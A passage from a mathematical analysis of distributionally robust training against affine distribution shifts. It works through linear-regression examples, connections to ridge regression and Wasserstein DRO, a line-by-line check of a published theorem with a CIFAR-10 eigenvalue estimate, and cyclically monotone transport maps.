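$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r + v^\top \tilde x)^2\big] - \kappa\|v\|^2 = \mathbb{E}[r^2] + 2c^\top v - v^\top(\kappa I - M)v,$$

where $c = \mathbb{E}[r\tilde x]$ and $M = \mathbb{E}[\tilde x \tilde x^\top]$. Let $\mu$ be the largest eigenvalue of $M$, which is the largest average of $(v^\top\tilde x)^2$ over vectors $v$ of length 1. If $\kappa > \mu$, the expression has its peak at $v = (\kappa I - M)^{-1}c$, and the worst-case loss is

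$$\mathbb{E}[r^2] + c^\top(\kappa I - M)^{-1}c.$$

If $\kappa < \mu$, the gain grows faster than the penalty in some direction, and the worst case is infinite. The penalty therefore caps the length of the weights at about $\sqrt{\lambda/\mu}$. This cap can be tight for raw images, because $\mu$ is at least 197 for 784 pixels with an average brightness of 0.5.

The vector $c$ measures how much the residual correlates with the inputs. Ordinary least squares with an intercept removes this correlation, because setting the derivatives with respect to $w$ and $b$ to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[rx] = 0$ and $\mathbb{E}[r] = 0$. So $c = 0$ at the least-squares solution $w_{LS}$, and by the previous section's argument for large $\lambda$, this solution also minimizes the worst-case loss. Here "large" means $\lambda \ge \mu\|w_{LS}\|^2$. A model without an intercept can have a nonzero average residual,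 and an offset can then increase the loss at any $\lambda$.

As an example, let $x$ be a single standard normal number and $y = 2x$ plus independent normal noise of variance 1. Then $M$ is the identity and $\mu = 1$. Least squares finds $w = 2$ and $b = 0$, with a loss of 1, all of it noise. (In every variant below, $b = 0$ remains the best intercept.) With $\lambda = 16$, the penalized worst-case loss is

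$$1 + (w-2)^2\,\frac{16}{16 - w^2}.$$

The worst-case loss is 2.07 at $w = 1$ and 3.29 at $w = 3$, while the ordinary loss is 2 at both. The adversary makes the loss curve steeper, particularly for large weights, but the minimum stays at $w = 2$.

The threshold for $\lambda$ in this example is 4. Below it, the least-squares solution has an infinite worst-case loss, and minimizing the formula with $\lambda$ in place of 16 gives $w = \lambda/2$. So lowering $\lambda$ from a high value does not change the trained model until $\lambda$ reaches 4. Below 4, the weight shrinks in proportion to $\lambda$.

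### Hard limits on scale and offset

Now replace the price by a limit. Suppose first that the adversary can only rescale the input, by at most 25% ($\epsilon_1 = 0.25$, no offset). The slope that the data experience is then anything between $0.75w$ and $1.25w$, and the worst-case loss is

$$1 + \big(|w - 2| + 0.25\,|w|\big)^2.$$

At $w = 2$ the worst-case loss is 1.25, up from 1. A smaller weight would give the adversary less to rescale, but each 0.01 taken off $w$ adds 0.01 to the first term and removes only 0.0025 from the second. The best weight is still 2, and no other linear predictor has a lower worst-case loss.

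If the adversary can instead add an offset of at most 0.5 ($\epsilon_2 = 0.5$, no rescaling), it shifts all predictions by up to $0.5|w|$, and the worst-case loss is

$$1 + (w-2)^2 + 0.25\,w^2.$$

This is ridge regression, also called least squares with weight decay. The worst-case loss is lowest at $w = 1.6$, where it is 1.80, compared with 2.00 at $w = 2$, but the loss on unchanged data rises from 1.00 to 1.16. The same derivation gives ridge regression for any number of inputs, with $\epsilon_2^2$ as the coefficient of the ridge term.

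The two limits have different effects because shrinking $w$ makes the slope too small. Rescaling the input also causes a slope error, so the two errors add before squaring. An offset shifts all predictions equally, which is unrelated to the slope error, so those two errors are squared separately and then added. The squared slope error therefore grows very little when $w$ is first reduced.

With several inputs, the matrix limit can also change the solution. Suppose there are two independent inputs with variances 1 and 0.25, true weights of 2 for both, and the same noise. With $\epsilon_1 = 0.25$, the weights that minimize the worst-case loss are 2 and 1.68, which give a loss of 1.46, compared with 1.50 for least squares. The second weight is smaller because the adversary's matrix can add some of the higher-variance input to the coordinate of the lower-variance one, and a smaller weight on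 that coordinate reduces the added error. The result that rescaling does not change the model therefore depends on the inputs having equal variance and no correlation.

Kuhn and colleagues describe DRO as a zero-sum game. If the game has an equilibrium, the robust model is also the best ordinary model for one "least favorable" distribution. In the example, this distribution comes from applying different maps to different shares of the data. For the offset, half the data move by +0.5 and half by −0.5, and ordinary least squares on this mixture gives exactly $w = 1.6$. For the rescaling, 62.5% of the data shrink by a quarter and 37.5% grow by a quarter, which gives $w = 2$. Training on randomly distorted copies could therefore replace the adversary, but only if the proportions are right. An even split between the two scales gives $w = 1.88$ and a worst-case loss of 1.35, which is worse than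 plain least squares.

### A separate change for every example

A per-example adversary sees each residual individually. If it pays $\lambda$ times the squared length of each offset, its best offset for an example is $w\,r/(\lambda - \|w\|^2)$, and the average loss becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda - \|w\|^2}\;\mathbb{E}[r^2].$$

The shared adversary increases only the part of the loss that correlates with the inputs, whereas this one multiplies everything, including the noise. With $\lambda = 16$ the factor is $16/(16 - w^2)$. The best weight is the smaller root of $2w^2 - 21w + 32 = 0$, about 1.85. (If each example could have its own matrix as well, the average loss would be infinite for every nonzero $w$, because a normal distribution produces arbitrarily large inputs and a matrix moves large inputs further at the same price.)

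The per-example adversary's best offset is itself an affine function of $x$ and $y$, since the residual is $w^\top x + b - y$. The shared adversary is therefore weaker in linear regression because its map cannot depend on the label, not because the map must be affine. Without the label, it cannot push overestimates up and underestimates down. *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Regret Optimal Control using the Wasserstein Distance* (2023) has a result consistent with this, for a quadratic loss without separate labels. In that setting, the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball is a linear image of the original one, even though the adversary may choose any distribution in the ball.

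Sources that disagree give the shared adversary a similar opening. Suppose two sources have the same input distribution but true slopes of 1 and 3, each with noise of variance 1. Pooled least squares again gives $w = 2$, but now the residuals within each source correlate with the inputs. With one penalized map per source, the worst-case loss is

$$1 + \frac{16}{16 - w^2}\big(1 + (w-2)^2\big).$$

This function differs from the one for the per-example adversary only in its constant, so the best weight is again 1.85. The disagreement between the sources, ±1 around the average slope, takes the place of the noise.

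The table shows the results for the single-source example. It includes a per-example adversary whose offsets have a root mean square of at most 0.5. The next subsections give the formula for this adversary. For the penalized adversaries, the table gives the worst-case loss after subtracting the penalty.

| Adversary | Best w | Worst-case loss there | Worst-case loss at w = 2 | Ordinary loss at best w |
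|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared map, λ = 16 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shared rescaling, at most 25% | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Shared offset, at most 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 1.16 |
| Separate offsets, λ = 16 | 1.85 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.02 |
| Separate offsets, root mean square at most 0.5 | 1.42 | 3.48 | 4.00 | 1.33 |

### Why a price cannot stand in for a limit

Reisizadeh and colleagues introduce $\lambda$ as a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for turning a limit into a price. The exact relation between the two has an extra term. For the shared offset, with $R(\delta)$ for the average loss after the offset, it is

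$$\max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon_2} R(\delta) = \min_{\gamma \ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\,\epsilon_2^2 + \max_\delta\big[R(\delta) - \gamma\,\delta^2\big]\Big\}.$$

*Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, 2016) uses the corresponding formula for Wasserstein balls. The minimizing multiplier $\gamma$ depends on the model. In the example it is $w^2$, so the first term, $\gamma\epsilon_2^2$, equals the ridge term $\epsilon_2^2 w^2$. Training with a fixed $\gamma$ makes this term constant, which removes the pressure to shrink the weights.

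A fixed penalty can still reproduce the constrained solution, but only by placing the model exactly on the boundary beyond which the adversary's gain is infinite. If the adversary can use only offsets and faces a fixed penalty coefficient $\lambda$, its best offset is zero while $w^2 < \lambda$, and its gain is infinite once $w^2 > \lambda$. Training then returns 2 or $\sqrt{\lambda}$, whichever is smaller, so getting $w = 1.6$ requires $\lambda = 2.56$. As the limit $\epsilon_2$ goes to zero, the matching coefficient goes to 4, not to infinity, so a small limit is not equivalent to a large penalty here. If someone trains this model with $\lambda = 16$ and then tests it against offsets of up to 0.5, the loss is 2.00, although 1.80 was possible.

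Sinha and colleagues deliberately made the same exchange, giving up a prescribed radius for a fixed penalty, because a high enough penalty makes the adversary's problem concave for smooth losses. In their setting the penalty changes the linear model only a little, as the 1.85 in the table shows. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found a modest effect for a neural network too. They fine-tuned an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, and attacked it with changes of limited length. At the middle of three attack strengths, the error rate was 55.4% after ordinary training and 47.8% with Sinha and colleagues' method. A variant that adds random noise to the adversary's steps reached 21.8% with the same penalty setting, but its error on clean pictures was 12.1% instead of 6.3%.

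Xu and Zhu blame the non-convex loss. The linear formula suggests a second cause. The adversary's gain is proportional to the squared residual, so it does not move examples that the model already fits, whereas random noise does. Xu and Zhu's experiment does not separate the two explanations.

### Robust least squares and regularization

The link between worst cases and penalties on the weights is older than adversarial training. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, minimized the worst-case residual when the data matrix and labels are uncertain within a known bound. Their algorithm needs about as much computation as one singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorization. They interpreted the method as Tikhonov regularization, the general form of ridge regression, with the bound on the data determining how strongly to regularize.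 Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997), in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*, solved a similar problem, aiming to avoid guarding against more uncertainty than the stated bounds imply.

To see where the regularization comes from, put the $N$ inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$ and let the adversary add any matrix $\Delta$ with $\|\Delta\|_F \le \eta$. The change moves the vector of predictions by $\Delta w$, whose length is at most $\eta\|w\|$. The adversary can point this movement along the existing residuals, so

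$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_F \le \eta} \|(X + \Delta)w - y\| = \|Xw - y\| + \eta\|w\|.$$

FLRA also uses the Frobenius norm, but to measure the map rather than the change to the whole dataset, as here. The rows of $\Delta$ can differ in any way, so the adversary can change each example separately within a shared budget. An affine map shared by all rows allows only changes of the form $\Delta = X(\Lambda - I)^\top + \mathbf{1}\delta^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. El Ghaoui and Lebret also studied perturbations with a known structure, such as matrices with constant diagonals, and showed how to solve those problems in polynomial time by semidefinite programming.

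Wasserstein DRO leads to the same formula. Blanchet and colleagues proved that if labels cannot change and the cost is squared distance, the worst mean squared error within radius $\rho$ is

$$\big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[r^2]} + \rho\,\|w\|\big)^2.$$

This is the robust least-squares result with $\rho = \eta/\sqrt{N}$, and it produces the last row of the table. Expanding the square gives $\mathbb{E}[r^2] + \rho^2\|w\|^2 + 2\rho\|w\|\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}$. The first two terms are the ridge objective from the shared offset. The third term is what the adversary gains by matching each offset to its residual. In the example, that gain accounts for most of the difference between the worst-case losses of 1.80 and 3.48.

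*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) notes that squared loss requires measuring shifts in the data by squared distance, since with plain distance the worst-case loss is infinite. An adversary could move a fraction $p$ of the data by $1/p$, for an average distance of 1, and raise the average loss by roughly $p \cdot (1/p)^2 = 1/p$, which grows without limit as $p$ shrinks. Plain distance works for logistic regression, whose loss grows only linearly. Blanchet and colleagues showed that the worst-case loss is then the average loss plus the radius times the norm of the weights.

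These equivalences give regularization a second meaning, but the radius usually represents sampling error rather than a change of camera. Kuhn and colleagues present robustness as protection against overfitting, with the ball around the training data representing the error of a finite sample. Blanchet and colleagues choose the smallest radius for which the true weights are a plausible solution at a given confidence level. This radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, and in their experiments their models did about as well as those tuned by cross-validation.

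A radius large enough to contain the true distribution would shrink much more slowly. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, cite a rate of $N^{-1/(d+1)}$. With 784 inputs, halving such a radius takes $2^{785}$ times as much data. The difference between two cameras does not shrink as $N$ grows, so a radius chosen for sampling error cannot be used to estimate how much affine shift to expect.

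### Reweighting that returns the ordinary classifier

Classification has a counterpart to the rescaling example, where the worst case rises but the solution doesn't change. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) studied DRO in which the adversary only changes the weights of examples. Suppose the adversary can at most double each weight, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A classifier with 10% errors then has a worst-case error of 20%, and one with 15% errors has a worst-case error of 30%. The adversary always moves weight from right answers to wrong ones, so the worst-case error depends only on the ordinary error and rises with it. Hu and colleagues proved that ordinary and worst-case error rank classifiers in the same order as long as the worst-case error is below 100%.

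Training normally uses a smooth substitute for this loss, such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues proved that with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, robust training still gives the optimal classifier for the training distribution. For finite data and models with a single output, they showed that every stationary point of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. The steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers but not more robust to shift.

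They expect regression to be different because the training loss is also the loss that matters in use. Even so, reweighting may not change the solution. In the running example, an adversary that can double weights puts all the weight on the half of the data with the largest residuals. This raises the loss at $w = 2$ from 1 to 1.86, but $w = 2$ remains optimal because the noise is symmetric and independent of $x$. Reweighting would change the solution if a straight line fitted some inputs worse than others.

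Hu and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the adversary having too much freedom, and propose restricting it with assumptions about the structure of the shift. Requiring the shift to be an affine map is one such restriction, but structure alone is not enough. In the linear model with a single source and $\lambda = 16$, training against the shared affine adversary still returns ordinary least squares, even though this adversary is far more restricted than the one Hu and colleagues consider.

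## What the norm penalty measures and why it holds the map near the identity

An adversary that can use any affine map without penalty can defeat every model that uses its input. The map $\Lambda = 0$ sends all pictures to the same point $\delta$, so no model can tell a dog from a truck. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the map $\Lambda = -I$ turns each picture into its photographic negative. A linear classifier that predicts the sign of $w^\top x$ then reverses every prediction, while the labels stay the same. An offset of $-t\,w$ lowers every output by $t\|w\|^2$, so the logistic loss on positive examples grows without limit as $t$ increases. Only $w = 0$ avoids this, with a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the same as guessing. Training against this adversary would therefore return a model that ignores the picture.

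In Frobenius norm, both matrices are far from the identity. A picture from CIFAR-10, which Reisizadeh and colleagues used in their experiments, has $d = 3{,}072$ entries, so $\|\Lambda - I\|_F^2$ is 3,072 for the collapse and 12,288 for the negative. But the adversary can get the same effect on a linear classifier much more cheaply. The reflection

$$\Lambda = I - \frac{2\,ww^\top}{\|w\|^2}$$

reverses only the direction that the classifier uses, and its squared norm distance from the identity is 4 in any dimension. It costs 200 at $\lambda = 50$ but only 0.4 at $\lambda = 0.1$, which is less than the loss of guessing. A small enough $\lambda$ makes the flip worthwhile.

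How near the identity does the penalty hold the map? Write $A = \Lambda - I$ and $r^2 = \|A\|_F^2 + \|\delta\|^2$. The identity costs nothing, so the adversary's best map must raise the loss by at least its own penalty, $\lambda r^2$. Suppose the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance that an input moves. The average displacement is at most $\sqrt{s}\,r$, where $s$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix $M = \mathbb{E}[\tilde x \tilde x^\top]$ from the previous section. (There it was $\mu$, which from here on is the mean input.) Hence $\lambda r^2 \le K\sqrt{s}\,r$, or

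$$r \le \frac{K\sqrt{s}}{\lambda}.$$

The squared loss of the linear model has no such $K$, so its worst case could be infinite. For a network with a finite $K$, the map stays finite at every $\lambda$, and its distance from the identity shrinks at least as fast as $1/\lambda$. But this guarantee is weak in practice. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that upper bounds on such constants reach about $10^6$ for AlexNet, one of the networks that Reisizadeh and colleagues trained.

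### Theorem 4, line by line

The norm penalty measures the map, whereas DRO limits how far the data distribution moves. Reisizadeh and colleagues connect the two in their Theorem 4. They define the transport cost $W_c(P, Q)$ as half the squared Wasserstein distance, so pairing $x$ with $x'$ costs $\tfrac12\|x - x'\|^2$. Let $S = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$. If $\lambda$ is at least the largest eigenvalue of $S$, the theorem gives

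$$W_c\big(P_x,\, P_{\Lambda x + \delta}\big) \;\le\; \max(\lambda, 1)\,\big(\|\Lambda - I\|_F^2 + \|\delta\|^2\big).$$

The proof takes five steps.

1. Pair every $x$ with its own image $\Lambda x + \delta$. This is one of the allowed pairings, so the cheapest one costs no more: $W_c \le \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|Ax + \delta\|^2$.
2. For any two vectors, $\|u + v\|^2 \le 2\|u\|^2 + 2\|v\|^2$, because the right side minus the left is $\|u - v\|^2$. With $u = Ax$ and $v = \delta$, the bound becomes $\mathbb{E}\|Ax\|^2 + \|\delta\|^2$.
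3. Since $\|Ax\|^2$ is the trace of $Ax\,x^\top A^\top$, its average is $\operatorname{tr}(A S A^\top)$.
4. No eigenvalue of $S$ exceeds $\lambda$, so $\operatorname{tr}(A S A^\top) \le \lambda \operatorname{tr}(A A^\top) = \lambda\|A\|_F^2$.
5. Finally, $\lambda\|A\|_F^2 + \|\delta\|^2 \le \max(\lambda, 1)\,(\|A\|_F^2 + \|\delta\|^2)$.

Step 3 in the paper's appendix has $\operatorname{tr}(AA^\top S)$, which can differ from the correct value when $A$ is not symmetric. The slip is harmless because step 4 bounds both expressions by the same amount.

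Step 2 loosens the bound by up to a factor of two. Bounding $A$ and $\delta$ together avoids this. $\mathbb{E}\|Ax + \delta\|^2$ is at most $s\,r^2$, so the transport cost is at most $\tfrac{s}{2}\,r^2$. Since $s$ exceeds the largest eigenvalue of $S$ by at most 1, a $\lambda$ of about half that eigenvalue is enough when the eigenvalue is large.

### The eigenvalue for CIFAR-10

The paper gives no value for the largest eigenvalue of $S$ on real data, but we can estimate it roughly for CIFAR-10. Pixel values in the experiments run from −1 to 1. The dataset's commonly used colour means and standard deviations imply an average squared pixel value of about 0.26, so $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$, the sum of all 3,072 eigenvalues, is about 786. The eigenvalues are very unequal because neighbouring pixels are similar and pictures differ in overall brightness. The first principal component, which is roughly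 overall brightness, accounts for about 29% of the variance, so the largest eigenvalue is about 225.

The largest eigenvalue is at least the average squared projection of a picture onto the unit vector with equal entries, which is $d$ times the average square of the picture's mean pixel value. For the eigenvalue to be 50 or less, a picture's mean pixel value would typically have to lie within 0.13 of mid-grey on a scale from −1 to 1. Photographs of aeroplanes against the sky and of animals in undergrowth vary more than this in brightness.

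Reisizadeh and colleagues tried $\lambda$ = 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5, 10 and 50. Even the largest is less than a quarter of 225, and less than half of the roughly 113 that the sharper version of the bound requires. If the estimate is even roughly right, the theorem's condition fails for every value they tried. The theorem's right-hand side also contains $\max(\lambda, 1)$, so it matches the penalty in FLRA only if $\lambda$ is at least 1, which the two smallest values are not.

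The theorem still applies to these experiments if the transport cost in the DRO problem is multiplied by a small enough factor $c$. The condition on the norm penalty is then $\lambda \ge cs/2$, which allows $c$ up to 0.44 for $\lambda = 50$ and 0.0009 for $\lambda = 0.1$. Reducing $c$ makes the DRO adversary stronger, so the theorem then relates FLRA to a much harsher problem than the one in the paper. A reviewer asked Reisizadeh and colleagues how to choose $\lambda$ for given limits on the shift. In the experiments they chose it by cross-validation, without using the theorem or the eigenvalue.

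### A lower bound is not a certificate

The DRO problem in the paper still restricts the adversary to affine maps, but it charges for transport instead of for the map:

$$\min_w \frac1n \sum_i \max_{\Lambda_i,\,\delta_i} \Big\{ R_i(\Lambda_i, \delta_i) - W_c\big(P^i_x,\, P^i_{\Lambda_i x + \delta_i}\big) \Big\}.$$

When the theorem applies and $\lambda \ge 1$, every map's norm penalty is at least as large as its transport cost. FLRA therefore subtracts at least as much from the same loss as DRO does, so its value can't exceed the DRO value. As Reisizadeh and colleagues correctly state, FLRA minimizes a lower bound on the DRO objective.

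A guarantee needs an upper bound on the true loss, which Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues get from DRO. If a Wasserstein ball is large enough to contain the true distribution, the true loss can't exceed the worst loss in the ball. A low FLRA value doesn't guarantee a low true loss, because some map with a high norm and a low transport cost may greatly increase the loss.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also derive the radius of a ball that contains the maps the adversary chooses in training. If the penalties $\lambda r^2$ of these maps average at most $\varepsilon^2$, then their average transport cost is also at most $\varepsilon^2$. This does not show that the model withstands the other shifts in that ball, including affine ones.

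The factor by which the penalty exceeds the transport cost also varies widely with the kind of change. For a uniform change of contrast, $A = aI$, the penalty is $\lambda a^2 d$ and the transport cost is $\tfrac12 a^2\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$. For an offset, the penalty is $\lambda\|\delta\|^2$ and the transport cost is $\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2$. For a stretch by a factor $1 + a$ along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, the penalty is $\lambda a^2$ and the transport cost is $\tfrac12 a^2 \cdot 225$. In each case the ratio of penalty to transport cost doesn't depend on the size of the change, and the table gives the ratios for the CIFAR-10 estimates.

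| Change | Penalty ÷ transport cost, λ = 225 | λ = 50 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 1,760 | 390 | 0.8 |
| Any offset | 450 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Stretch along the top direction | 2 | 0.44 | 0.0009 |

The Frobenius norm weights every direction equally, including the thousands in which pictures hardly vary. A uniform contrast change stretches every direction, so each one adds to the penalty. The norm penalty therefore pushes the adversary away from uniform contrast changes and towards maps that act on a few high-variance directions. At $\lambda = 50$, FLRA penalizes the contrast stretch less than the full transport penalty in the problem above, so its value is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the value of that problem.

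### The exact distance for symmetric maps

For one class of affine maps, step 1 of the proof loses nothing. If $\Lambda$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, the squared Wasserstein distance between the inputs and their images is exactly

$$W^2 = \mathbb{E}\|Ax + \delta\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(A\Sigma A) + \|A\mu + \delta\|^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the inputs. The trace measures how much the map changes the spread of the data, and the last term how far it moves their centre.

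The formula rests on a fact from optimal transport. Uscidda and Cuturi (2023), in *The Monge Gap*, describe Brenier's theorem: when cost is squared distance, the best map from one continuous distribution to another is the gradient of a convex function. Mathematicians call it the Brenier map. An affine map $\Lambda x + \delta$ with a symmetric matrix is the gradient of

$$\psi(x) = \tfrac12 x^\top \Lambda x + \delta^\top x,$$

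and this function is convex exactly when $\Lambda$ has no negative eigenvalues.

When $\psi$ is convex, the map $\nabla\psi$ moves points by the smallest average squared distance of any map that produces the same distribution of images. The proof also works for a finite dataset. Let $z$ have the distribution of the images, paired with $x$ in any way. The average of $\|x - z\|^2$ equals $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[x^\top z]$, and only the last term depends on the pairing. Define $\psi^*(z) = \sup_x \{x^\top z - \psi(x)\}$. Then $x^\top z \le \psi(x) + \psi^*(z)$, with equality if $z = \nabla\psi(x)$. The average of the right side is the same for every pairing, so $\mathbb{E}[x^\top z]$ is largest, and the average squared distance smallest, when each $x$ is paired with its own image $\nabla\psi(x)$.

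The first section's example of a Wasserstein distance is of this type. The map $1.25x + 1$ moves half the mass from 0 to 1 and half from 4 to 6. The mean is 2, the variance is 4 and $A = 0.25$, so the formula gives $0.25 + 1.5^2 = 2.5$, the squared distance found there. Half of this, 1.25, is the transport cost in Theorem 4. The average of $x^2$ is 8, so the theorem's bound is $8 \times (0.0625 + 1) = 8.5$.

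Changes of contrast and white balance have diagonal matrices with positive entries, so the exact formula covers them. It doesn't cover a shear, whose matrix is not symmetric, or the reflection from the start of this section, which has an eigenvalue of −1.

### Rotations can be free for the distribution and ruinous for the model

Let the input be a two-dimensional standard normal vector, whose distribution looks the same from every angle. Turning it by 90° replaces $(x_1, x_2)$ by $(-x_2, x_1)$. The new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, so the transport cost is 0. But

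$$\Lambda - I = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \|\Lambda - I\|_F^2 = 4.$$

Now let the label be the sign of $x_1$, and let the model predict the sign of its first input coordinate. After the turn, that coordinate is $-x_2$ instead of $x_1$. Since $x_2$ is unrelated to the label, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. For a turn by an angle $\theta$, the squared norm is $4 - 4\cos\theta$ and the error rate is $\theta/180°$. Every map in the next table leaves the input distribution unchanged.

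| Map | ‖Λ − I‖²_F | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Turn by 10° | 0.06 | 94% |
| Turn by 45° | 1.17 | 75% |
| Turn by 90° | 4 | 50% |
| Reflection of x₁ | 4 | 0% |
| Turn by 180° | 8 | 0% |

A penalty on the map therefore discourages all five of these maps, while a penalty on the input distribution permits them all. The distribution penalty fails in the one-dimensional regression from the previous section, where $x$ is standard normal and $y = 2x$ plus noise. Flipping $x$ to $-x$ leaves the input distribution unchanged, so it incurs no penalty, and the worst-case loss is the same for the weights $w$ and $-w$. That loss is also convex in $w$, because it is a maximum of convex functions, so $w = 0$ minimizes it. The DRO problem thus returns a model that ignores its input, with a loss of 5, however large the transport penalty. FLRA's objective is a lower bound on the DRO objective, but it is a much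 better training objective in this example. With $\lambda = 16$, FLRA returns $w = 2$ with a loss of 1, because the flip incurs a penalty of 64 and would raise the loss only from 1 to 17.

Real pictures are not normal vectors, and turning them in pixel space (unlike turning them on the page) generally changes their distribution a great deal. The free maps are an extreme case of something more general, though. Any $\Lambda$ is a product $HQ$, where $H$ is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues and $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. For standard normal inputs, $\Lambda x$ has the same distribution as $Hx$, so $Q$ contributes nothing to the shift. It does add to the norm:

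$$\|HQ - I\|_F^2 = \|H - I\|_F^2 + 2\big(\operatorname{tr} H - \operatorname{tr}(HQ)\big),$$

and the last bracket is never negative.

### Carrying the labels along

The DRO problem above goes wrong because its transport cost compares only inputs. The usual remedy, which Sinha and colleagues adopted, is to transport whole examples $(x, y)$ and assign infinite cost to any change of label.

With labels fixed, an example can be matched only with examples of the same label. The squared distance is then the average, over labels, of the squared distance each class moves. In the two-dimensional example, the inputs with label +1 fill the right half of the plane. Rotating them by 90° moves them to the upper half, at a squared distance of about 1.7, which is still less than the average of 4 when each point is matched with its own image. In the regression example, flipping the input has a squared distance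 of 3.2 instead of 0. At $w = 2$ the flip adds 16 to the loss, so a penalty of more than 5 per unit of squared distance outweighs this increase.

A distance of zero now means that the joint distribution of inputs and labels is unchanged. Maps at zero distance are therefore harmless, because they don't change any model's average loss. Theorem 4 still holds because pairing each $x$ with its own image never changes a label. FLRA remains a lower bound on this version of the problem under the same condition on $\lambda$.

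### What an unrestricted adversary would do

A reviewer of Reisizadeh and colleagues' paper suggested dropping the affine form and letting each device's distribution vary freely within a Wasserstein distance. The worst-case shift would then be non-affine. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues analysed the penalized version of this adversary, whose objective subtracts $\lambda$ times the squared distance, and proved that its best map is cyclically monotone.

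This term describes maps that waste no movement. Take any finite set of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and the destinations $T(x_1), \dots, T(x_k)$. The map $T$ is cyclically monotone if no reshuffling of the destinations lowers the total squared distance:

$$\sum_i \|x_i - T(x_i)\|^2 \le \sum_i \|x_i - T(x_{\sigma(i)})\|^2 \quad \text{for every permutation } \sigma.$$

In one dimension this just means that $T$ never decreases, so a flip is not cyclically monotone.

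The proof of their result compares destinations. The best destination for $x_i$ maximizes the loss there minus $\lambda$ times the squared distance from $x_i$, so it is at least as good for $x_i$ as any other point's destination. When we sum these comparisons over a permutation of the destinations, each destination appears once on both sides, so the losses cancel and only the distances remain. The argument does not require a concave loss or a continuous distribution, but the losses cancel only if they depend on the destination alone. When labels stay fixed, as in the paper's image experiments, the argument works within each label but not across labels. The per-example adversary from the linear model fits this pattern, since for a given $y$ its map has the matrix $I + ww^\top/(\lambda - \|w\|^2)$, which is symmetric and has only positive eigenvalues.

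Standard adversarial training can miss this optimum because it searches from each example separately and may stop at a local maximum. In an example from the paper, the loss has two peaks and $\lambda = 3$. Gradient ascent moves the point (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and the point (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00), for a total squared distance of 36.6. Swapping the destinations gives the same losses but reduces the total squared distance to 28.0.

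The Monge gap of a map measures this waste. It is the average squared displacement under the map minus the squared Wasserstein distance between the original distribution and the resulting one. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the map is optimal. Uscidda and Cuturi introduced it as a penalty for learning efficient transport maps. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues proved that an adversary's penalized loss falls short of the maximum by at least $\lambda$ times its Monge gap, because the adversary could reach the same distribution with a smaller average squared displacement. On CIFAR-10 they measured a small gap, about 0.0008, for the usual per-example search. With their $\lambda$ of 30, this implies a shortfall of at least 0.024.

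A 90° turn of a standard normal vector has an average squared displacement of 4, but it leaves the distribution unchanged, so the distance is 0 and all of the movement is unnecessary. If the two coordinates have variances 4 and 1, the turn swaps the variances, with an average squared displacement of 10. Halving the first coordinate and doubling the second gives the same distribution with an average squared displacement of 2, so the Monge gap is 8.

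### Which affine maps are cyclically monotone

An affine map $\Lambda x + \delta$ is cyclically monotone on the whole space exactly when $\Lambda$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. This follows from a theorem of Rockafellar, which Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use, that cyclically monotone maps are those that follow the gradient of a convex function. If $\Lambda x + \delta$ is the gradient of a convex function, then $\Lambda$ is that function's matrix of second derivatives, so it is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Conversely, if $\Lambda$ has these properties, the quadratic function $\psi$ given earlier is convex and has gradient $\Lambda x + \delta$.

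Detecting a rotation can require permuting the destinations of more than two points. Suppose the six corners of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1 are turned by 60° about the centre. Each corner moves to the next, for a total squared distance of 6. Exchanging any two destinations raises the total, because the turn is less than 90°. Leaving all six points in place gives the same hexagon with a total squared distance of 0. Detecting smaller turns requires longer cycles, so the definition covers permutations of any length.

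On a finite training set, even rotations can be efficient. Suppose a map moves every picture by less than half the distance between the two closest pictures. Each moved picture is then closer to its own original than to any other, so no reassignment can reduce the total squared movement. The Monge gap on the sample is therefore zero, and the squared distance between the original and moved samples is $\mathbb{E}\|Ax + \delta\|^2$ for any matrix $A$ that meets this condition. Many small maps do, because pictures with 3,072 pixel values usually lie far apart. Such a small rotation is efficient on the 5,000 training pictures of one device, even though it wastes movement on the underlying distribution.

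One of the two training methods of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues rules out wasteful maps by representing the adversary's map as the gradient of a neural network that is convex in its input. The network's last layer includes a quadratic and a linear term. The gradient of these two terms alone is an affine map whose matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so an affine adversary of this type is the simplest case of their method.

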